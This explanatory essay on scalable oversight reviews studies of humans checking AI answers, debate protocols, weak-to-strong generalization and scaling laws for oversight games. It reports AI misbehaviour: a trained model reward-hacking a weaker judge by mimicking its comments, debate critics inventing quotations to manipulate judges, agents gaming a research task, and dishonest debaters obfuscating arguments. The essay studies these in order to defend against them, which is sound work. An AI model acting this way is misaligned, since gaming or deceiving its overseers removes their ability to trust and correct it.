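The best explanation is that people could check the quotations. A law student can see whether the date is in the highlighted line much faster than they can find it in 55 pages. A rater given an argument that a message is truthful can only reread the same conversation and decide whether the argument is convincing. The court assistant did show its verdicts, so hiding the verdict may matter less when people can quickly test it.

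The studies also differ in other ways. The law students had 80 minutes of training, while most of the other raters were members of the public with none. The court assistant was also right far more often than Sonnet, so trusting it usually led to the right answer. Nobody has tested quotations and candidate answers with the same people on the same tasks across several fields, which would help separate these explanations.

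The engineer reviewing refund code would probably get more help from an assistant that produced a failing test or pointed to a line that pays the same customer twice than from one that called the change "likely safe". But evidence can mislead by omission. If the assistant quotes nine correct lines and leaves out the faulty tenth, she will find no errors in what it quoted and may miss the bug.

Results from other fields also suggest that useful teamwork is hard to achieve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results. But the experiments varied widely, and only 171 of the results allowed a comparison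 with AI alone.

### As the AI improves

People can correct an AI system only when it is wrong, so the opportunity has to shrink as the system approaches perfect accuracy. If p is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of its mistakes that people get right, then

opportunity = (1 − p) × q

The table shows what would happen if Sonnet's accuracy rose while the unassisted committees were still right on 36.7% of the questions it got wrong and wrong on 23.7% of the questions it got right.

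| AI accuracy | Only people right | Only AI right | Good answers lost per mistake corrected, if people always decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 21.3% | 5.8 |
| 95% | 1.8% | 22.5% | 12 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 64 |

At 95% accuracy, letting people decide every case would make sense only if accepting a wrong AI answer did more than twelve times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That can easily be true, since rejecting a good refund change might waste an hour of the engineer's time, while accepting a bad one might cost the shop thousands of dollars. At 99% accuracy, though, even the engineer would have to choose carefully when to intervene, which makes the failure of routing more serious.

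Experiments on human-AI teams show a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Where people were better than the AI, teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, simply pairing a person with an AI should help less often.

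The catch rate q may change too. It could fall if AI developers fix the obvious mistakes first and leave the subtle ones. But people might keep catching mistakes that depend on something the AI doesn't know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the overlap between what people and AI know about a subject stays roughly the same across model generations, as long as the AI's sources stay the same. The engineer may know that the shop promised refunds to certain customers by phone, and a more capable model trained on the same data still wouldn't know it. This advantage would shrink if the company gave its agents access to its calls and messages.

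As an AI system becomes more accurate, a company may give it more work and trust it with bigger decisions, so each remaining mistake could do more damage.

### Measuring again with each new model

A direct test would give the same questions to each new generation of AI and to comparable groups of people, with and without AI help. If people kept catching about 37% of the AI's mistakes as those mistakes became rarer, the checking gap would be stable by this measure. If the catch rate fell with each generation, the gap would be widening. Comparing the catch rates with and without help would show whether the help was slowing the decline or adding to it.

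Nobody seems to have published a series like this for oversight. The closest evidence, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), is about ordinary office work. More than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 models. On the self-contained tasks, expert graders gave the weakest models working alone about 3.5 out of 7 and the strongest between 5 and 6. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models one possible reason, that people misjudge how capable the AI is and put their effort in the wrong places.

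The office results suggest that a person's contribution can turn negative within a few model generations. But these people were trying to produce good work, and an overseer who only approves or rejects a draft can't make it worse by rewriting it. The shortfall of 0.35 that Vaccaro and colleagues found is larger than the 0.23 in their 2024 analysis, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true shortfall may not have changed.

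Shi and colleagues reused two of Xu and colleagues' datasets, but the results of the two studies are hard to compare. Unassisted committees scored 69% on factual research in the earlier study and 80% in the later one. On transcripts of possible sabotage by agents, the scores were 42% and 61%. People can't have improved that much in under a year, so most of the difference must come from who took part and how the researchers ran the studies. Variation that large could easily hide a change in the AI's effect on people.

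The choice of questions can also hide a trend. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected one about hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. This makes sense for a single study, since people would otherwise have almost nothing to correct. But if researchers always choose questions that are hard for the latest models, the opportunity could stay near 13% while people contribute less and less to the AI's work as a whole.

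Keeping the old questions avoids that problem but makes the measurement less precise. An AI that is 99% accurate would make only about 40 mistakes on 3,957 questions, and a catch rate based on 40 mistakes has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The AI would have to answer about 137,000 questions to make as many mistakes as Sonnet did. Researchers could use far fewer questions by planting mistakes, but people may find planted mistakes easier to catch than the ones a very capable system makes on its own.

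## Judges weaker than the AI systems they judge

None of the AI assistants in those studies had an incentive to expose a mistake. *Debate* creates one by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, picks the winner.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater benefits from finding flaws in the other's case. After training, the developer can use the system's answers without holding a debate each time. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

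*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about a large pull request between the debater who wrote the code and an opponent. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces through the function to show that the value is right, and the opponent objects to a single step, a call to a software library. When the coder cites the library's documentation, the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

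### How a debate narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues give a more exact example, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to count them all. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to seven. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong figure, and they split that half again.

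| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The debate would need about 20 splits for a million numbers and about 30 for a billion.

Irving and colleagues generalized the idea using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

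The proof relies on the fact that every problem in PSPACE fits the pattern

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is a check that runs in polynomial time. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until H confirms her answer. If the formula is false, Bob always has a reply that makes H fail. The judge only has to apply H to the debate that took place, without exploring the alternatives. By contrast, a judge who checks a single answer with no opponent can handle only problems whose correct solutions are easy to verify, like the round trip through a network.

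Debate could also shrink the volume gap. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made of s elementary steps, the answer is at most

log₂(s) + 3

Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, that is about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. If the AI's computation doubled in length every 3.6 months, the judge would have about three more bits to read each year, which anybody could keep up with.

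These theorems assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. The assumption about computing power turned out to matter a lot. Irving and colleagues call the link to real AI systems an analogy.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob caught Alice because he could count primes himself. If he couldn't, he would have to guess which half contained the lie at each of the 20 splits, and he would guess right every time in about one in a million debates. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into sub-claims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false, even when both debaters know that one must be. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had emerged without prompting in early experiments.

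The first reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), limited what the honest debater has to do. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the work is, so a person training an AI to write contracts might read a few sentences' worth of each contract, whether it is 10 pages long or 1,000. However, the debater must be able to write out a complete argument that careful people could check line by line. For the refund code, that would mean documenting why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

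In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't show that his doubts are unreasonable, and he wins. But Alice also loses with true arguments whose conclusion would change if the probabilities shifted slightly. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined this condition badly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected it.

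*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because most published papers in a field support it, and claims that two-thirds do. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of the field's papers. When Bob picks at random from the papers she says support the method, his chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4, even if he has no idea where the lie is.

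If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the method, one false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, she loses if he points out that her argument is too delicate.

Checking a paper may require another debate of the same kind. If Bob has a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level, his chance of doing so at all d levels is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how they reach them.

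That limit is a problem for software, because refund code may be safe only if all of 1,000 sub-claims about it are true. Alice then needs to lie about only one of them, and a random check finds the lie one time in 1,000. Bob could object that her argument is too fragile, but the same objection would apply to perfect code. Several overlapping tests of each behaviour would make her argument less fragile, because it would no longer depend on any single claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores another option, in which a single AI system proves its answers to the judge without a second debater.

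### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Real judges are people or AI models with biases, so whether any of this works in practice has to be tested. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman and colleagues, reported an influential early result, though it didn't involve debate. People who questioned an unreliable chatbot about difficult multiple-choice questions did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Some questions required factual knowledge that people lacked. Others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question, so people mainly lacked information about it.

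Teams can get results like these without any real checking. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores 47.5%. The chatbot scores 65%, and does equally well whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the chatbot on everything else, she scores 75.5%, which beats both. But she hasn't caught any of the chatbot's errors on questions she couldn't answer herself. If a newer chatbot scores 99%, her advantage over it falls from 10.5 points to 0.3.

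Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for signs of this strategy in the original transcripts. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People who sent no messages did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It didn't appear on the story questions, where hardly anyone could have known the answer in advance. These results fit the idea that people were deferring to the chatbot, but they don't prove it, because people may have asked more about the harder questions.

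The researchers then ran two experiments in which the judges lacked expertise. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes the first in full. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, whose own answer was wrong for exactly one of each person's four questions. Half of them first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers, a very short debate.

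People averaged 55% alone, 69% with the chatbot, and 73% with the chatbot if they had also read the two arguments. They would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's original answers.

The cases where the chatbot was wrong are more informative about oversight. People reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies, so questioning the chatbot exposed roughly a fifth of its errors. People who had read both arguments did significantly better when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Shi and colleagues found that a list of candidate answers made people worse at catching errors, but their comparison was with people who had no AI help, so the two results needn't conflict.

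The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 75%.

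Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that it must be right. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants did move further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But where it was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would have led a non-expert towards the truth.

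#### A fair comparison

Many debate experiments use *consultancy* as the control condition, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Usually the experimenter assigns the answer, and it is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, so debate can look better than consultancy without being very good.

*Open consultancy* is a stricter control. The AI system argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, so a judge who believes everything scores as well as the AI does. In both debate and open consultancy, judges can answer what they know and defer on the rest, and this strategy gives debate no advantage. If debate still produces better judgments, the opponent's arguments must have helped the judges. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight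 method had beaten open consultancy.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

Most early debate experiments made the judge weaker by withholding information from it. Irving and colleagues had two debaters reveal pixels from a handwritten digit to an image classifier. When the classifier saw only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the human judge couldn't read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

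All these judges lacked information, which is a poor substitute for lacking ability, because someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it. An overseer facing a much more capable AI system might have all the evidence and be unable to follow it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the story too. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges had all the information and lacked only ability. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

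### Judges who see everything and still struggle

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain these mixed results. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The control was open consultancy.

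Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
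| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The judge checked the critic's claims in the first three rows, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a company could measure whether its critic is better than its judge and whether the judge checks the criticism. The result also answers the deference objection for these AI judges, at least on code and logic.

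The evidence for human judges is weaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were at a disadvantage because they lacked knowledge of the subject, not because a text was hidden from them. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

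In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so random guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, which gives the 57.6% a margin of error of roughly ten points. Carro and colleagues also assigned the consultant's answer, so their experiment doesn't rule out that people would have done as well by trusting an honest adviser.

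Combining judges helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing. Confidence was also somewhat informative, since judgments with at least 75 out of 100 confidence were right 74% of the time. An overseer could use confidence to decide which questions to check again.

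Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same experiment. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models knew far more about the topics than the human judges did. Debate may lower the accuracy of a judge who is usually right already, because it exposes the judge to a fluent case for the wrong answer.

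### AI critics and their false alarms

Much of debate's benefit may come from its first criticism. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict as they had with rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. An AI critic that reads an answer once and lists its flaws would cost less to run than a debate. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critics helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for AI-written code in 2024. In both studies people could see the work, so the critics made up for people's limited skill or attention.

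Critics also report flaws that don't exist. In the successful debates, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before, so false alarms weren't a serious problem. But these judges checked the criticism, and false alarms do more damage when the reader has no way to check it.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the AI being checked improves. Suppose a critic catches 75% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the refund agent sends 500 changes a month and 20 are faulty, the critic flags 63, of which 15 are faulty. If a better agent sends 500 with only 5 faulty, the critic flags about 53, of which about 4 are faulty. The share of correct warnings falls from 24% to 7% even though the critic hasn't changed, and the engineer would have good reason to ignore them. To keep the share at 24%, the critic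 would have to cut its false alarms by about three-quarters.

The other worry is that a model might learn to make subtler mistakes faster than it learns to find them. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but that their own answers were harder to criticise. If the second trend is stronger, the checking gap widens. Elasky and colleagues found that models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when judging solutions, which suggests that finding mistakes is still easier than avoiding them. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a judge that approved every solution would already be right about 60% to 74% of the time. The figures also come from one generation of models, so they don't show whether the advantage is growing or shrinking.

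### What happens when the AI trains against its judge

All these experiments measured a judge at one point in time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed a judge while the AI system it judged improved. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so it lacked ability rather than information. Training changed the stronger model but not the judge.

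Without a critic, the model soon began *reward hacking*, earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. It wrote comments made to look like the judge's. About 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell. Mitchell and colleagues had warned of such a loop with human reviewers. In this case the judge was an AI, and the training itself widened the checking gap.

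Adding a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the gain of about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

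This is also a tough version of the open consultancy test, because the model without a critic chose its own answers and was trained to persuade the judge. Debate passed, but the judge was an AI and the problems had definite answers.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The weaker judge deteriorated faster, but letting the model reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single criticism. Within this range, more debate could make up for a weaker judge. If that held across generations of AI, overseers might be able to add rounds of debate to stop the gap in checking from growing along with the gap in skill, but one experiment with one extra round is far from enough to show that it would hold.

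In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters. The researchers think debate training probably leads debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the critic from dominating, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error.

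A critic that can identify correct solutions may still struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of the critic on the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another version for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. If so, a better critic alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

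## Weaker AI models overseeing stronger ones

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a strong model learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes. A milder problem is that a strong model trained on a weaker overseer's verdicts could learn to repeat the overseer's errors and end up no better than the overseer. But it could also end up better if it can already do the task and the verdicts only need to show which task to do.

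### Training on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested how well a stronger model learns from a weaker overseer, using a small AI model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do without the labeling mistakes. The paper uses the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the larger model outperforms the small one that labeled its training data.

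The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieves:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a small model classifies refund changes as sound or faulty with 60% accuracy. A large model trained on its labels reaches 75%, and the same large model trained on correct labels reaches 90%. Training on the small model's labels therefore recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. If the large model had copied every label, including the wrong ones, its accuracy would be 60% and the PGR would be zero.

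The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student grows and the supervisor stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% for some small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | PGR falls |
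| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

The loss can grow even if the PGR holds steady. If the large model's ceiling in the refund example rose from 90% to 95% and the PGR stayed at 50%, the student would reach 77.5%, which is 17.5 points short of its ceiling, up from 15. Holding the loss at 15 points would take a PGR of 57%. PGR did rise in the language tests, but it fell in chess. The third task had the worst results, and it is the closest to real oversight because AI companies use such reward models to train their chatbots.

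Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though the training rewarded copying. But when the gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues countered this by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

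They also tried crossing the gap in several steps, with a small model teaching a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the largest. This helped on chess, where small gaps had worked much better than large ones. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on reward modelling, so a chain of teachers isn't a general solution.

Two differences from the real problem probably make these results look too good. Future models will have been trained extensively to predict what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than these models copied a small model's errors. The test questions also covered things people already know how to do, and similar material was probably in the training data. Superhuman skills might be harder to draw out, because no human text demonstrates them.

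### What later studies found

Follow-up studies suggest that the size of the gap and what the two models know both matter. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size, but it also found that larger students gained more. A student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gained more from a supervisor with 3 billion than a student with 3 billion did from a supervisor with 1.5 billion. If both patterns hold as AI improves, the outcome would depend on whether the students' growing ability outweighs the growing gap.

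Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. This held after allowing for the difference in accuracy, although the correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35. Compared with the untrained students, accuracy was on average 4.1 points higher for the supervisors, 7.4 points higher for the trained students, and 11.2 points higher for students trained on correct labels. Those averages imply a PGR of 46%. The students could also learn things from the supervisors that they hadn't known, so Goel and colleagues put the true ceiling on improvement higher, at 14.1 points, which lowers the PGR to 33%.

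Weak supervision can also leave the student worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had supervisors label images with kinds of corruption absent from their training data. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than the supervisor. This is worrying for oversight because an overseer is most likely to face unfamiliar work when a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

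Collecting more labels won't necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that there must be enough weakly labelled data to convey the task, but not so much that the student also learns the teacher's errors. It cites large experiments in which adding labels eventually erased the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher. More hopefully, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that in a simplified kind of model, the student can always improve faster with scale than the teacher does if most of the teacher's error is random. This is because the student can average away random errors, though not mistakes the teacher makes every time.

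An overseer who judges models only by their training scores can prefer the wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama models reached perfect training scores faster than Qwen models but did worse on new problems. Models that reached the maximum score quickly often gave correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests they were memorising.

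Other methods require less of the weak model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of labelling or judging them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how a small model that is better at the task differs from a worse one, and trains the large model to change in the same direction, so the large model never has to imitate a weaker one. Both methods avoid the worst of the copying problem, but somebody still has to know which criticisms are sound or which small model is better.

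#### Letting AI search for a better method

The highest PGR comes from a study in which AI did the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

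If AI can improve oversight methods this quickly, the overseer's tools might keep up with the models. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR score calculated from the correct answers. An overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have those answers, so she couldn't run the same search on the task she cared about. She would have to find a method on a task with known answers and hope that it also worked on hers.

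According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not used in their search. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only one method and suspect they didn't adapt it well enough, so a better attempt might succeed.

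The agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The agents found methods quickly, but people still had to check whether those methods did what they appeared to do.

### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied oversight when the stronger model works against its overseer. This is a harder case than weak-to-strong training, where the student isn't trying to mislead its teacher. They had up to 14 models play both roles against one another in games that either the overseer or the overseen model wins.

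Every model gets two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role, since a model might be good at catching deception but bad at deceiving. As in chess, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and its opponent's.

The researchers compared these game ratings with general skill, as measured by scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. These scores are also Elo ratings, so a 400-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

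They expected the relationship between general skill and skill at a particular game to be a rising line with a plateau at each end. If g is the general rating, the game rating is

- E₁ when g is below g₁
- E₁ + slope × (g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is above g₂

A toddler who can't follow the rules of chess is on the lower plateau, where being slightly cleverer doesn't help. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses are on the upper plateau, because they would always draw even if they were cleverer. To test the idea, Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The ratings showed both plateaus, and the upper one began where the programs had found the strategy.

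They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's rating as general skill rises | Overseen model's rating as general skill rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays flat |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden opponent | Rises faster | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a hidden fault | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
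| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a program with a working hidden fault. But the overseer was no less likely to spot a working fault when a more capable model had written it, so the steep rise reflects better programming rather than better concealment.

### When a constant gap gets worse

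Suppose the overseer has general rating x and the overseen model is u points ahead. Write α for the slope of the overseer's line and β for the slope of the overseen model's line. On the sloping parts of both lines, the overseen model's lead in the game is

c + β × u + (β − α) × x

where c is its lead over the overseer when both have a general rating of zero. The middle term is the cost of the gap. The last term shows what happens when both models improve and the gap between them stays the same.

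If the slopes are equal, the last term is zero, and the overseer's chance of winning stays the same as long as the gap in general capability does. If β is larger than α, the overseer's chance of winning falls as both models improve, even if that gap stays constant. For example, suppose α is 0.5, β is 1, and the overseer currently wins half the time. After both models gain 400 general points, the overseen model has gained 400 points in the game and the overseer only 200, so the overseer wins just 24% of the time. With the slopes reversed, it would win 76% of the time.

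This complicates the lag model, in which a trusted checker stays a fixed distance behind the newest system. A fixed distance is enough only when β is no larger than α. Otherwise the overseer has to gain β/α points of general skill for every point the overseen model gains. In the example, it has to gain two points for every one, which a checker following behind can't do for long. In Debate, where the overseen models' ratings stayed flat, a widening gap would do almost no harm by itself.

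Whether the gap narrows can also depend on which model plateaus first. If the overseen model reaches its upper plateau while the overseer is still improving, the overseer catches up regardless of the earlier slopes. If the overseer reaches its plateau first, a favourable slope no longer helps.

### A chain of overseers

An overseer could supervise a much stronger system through a series of intermediate models, each helping to oversee the next, as in recursive reward modelling. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. It uses the same idea as the chain of teachers on the chess puzzles, except that every overseen model is an opponent.

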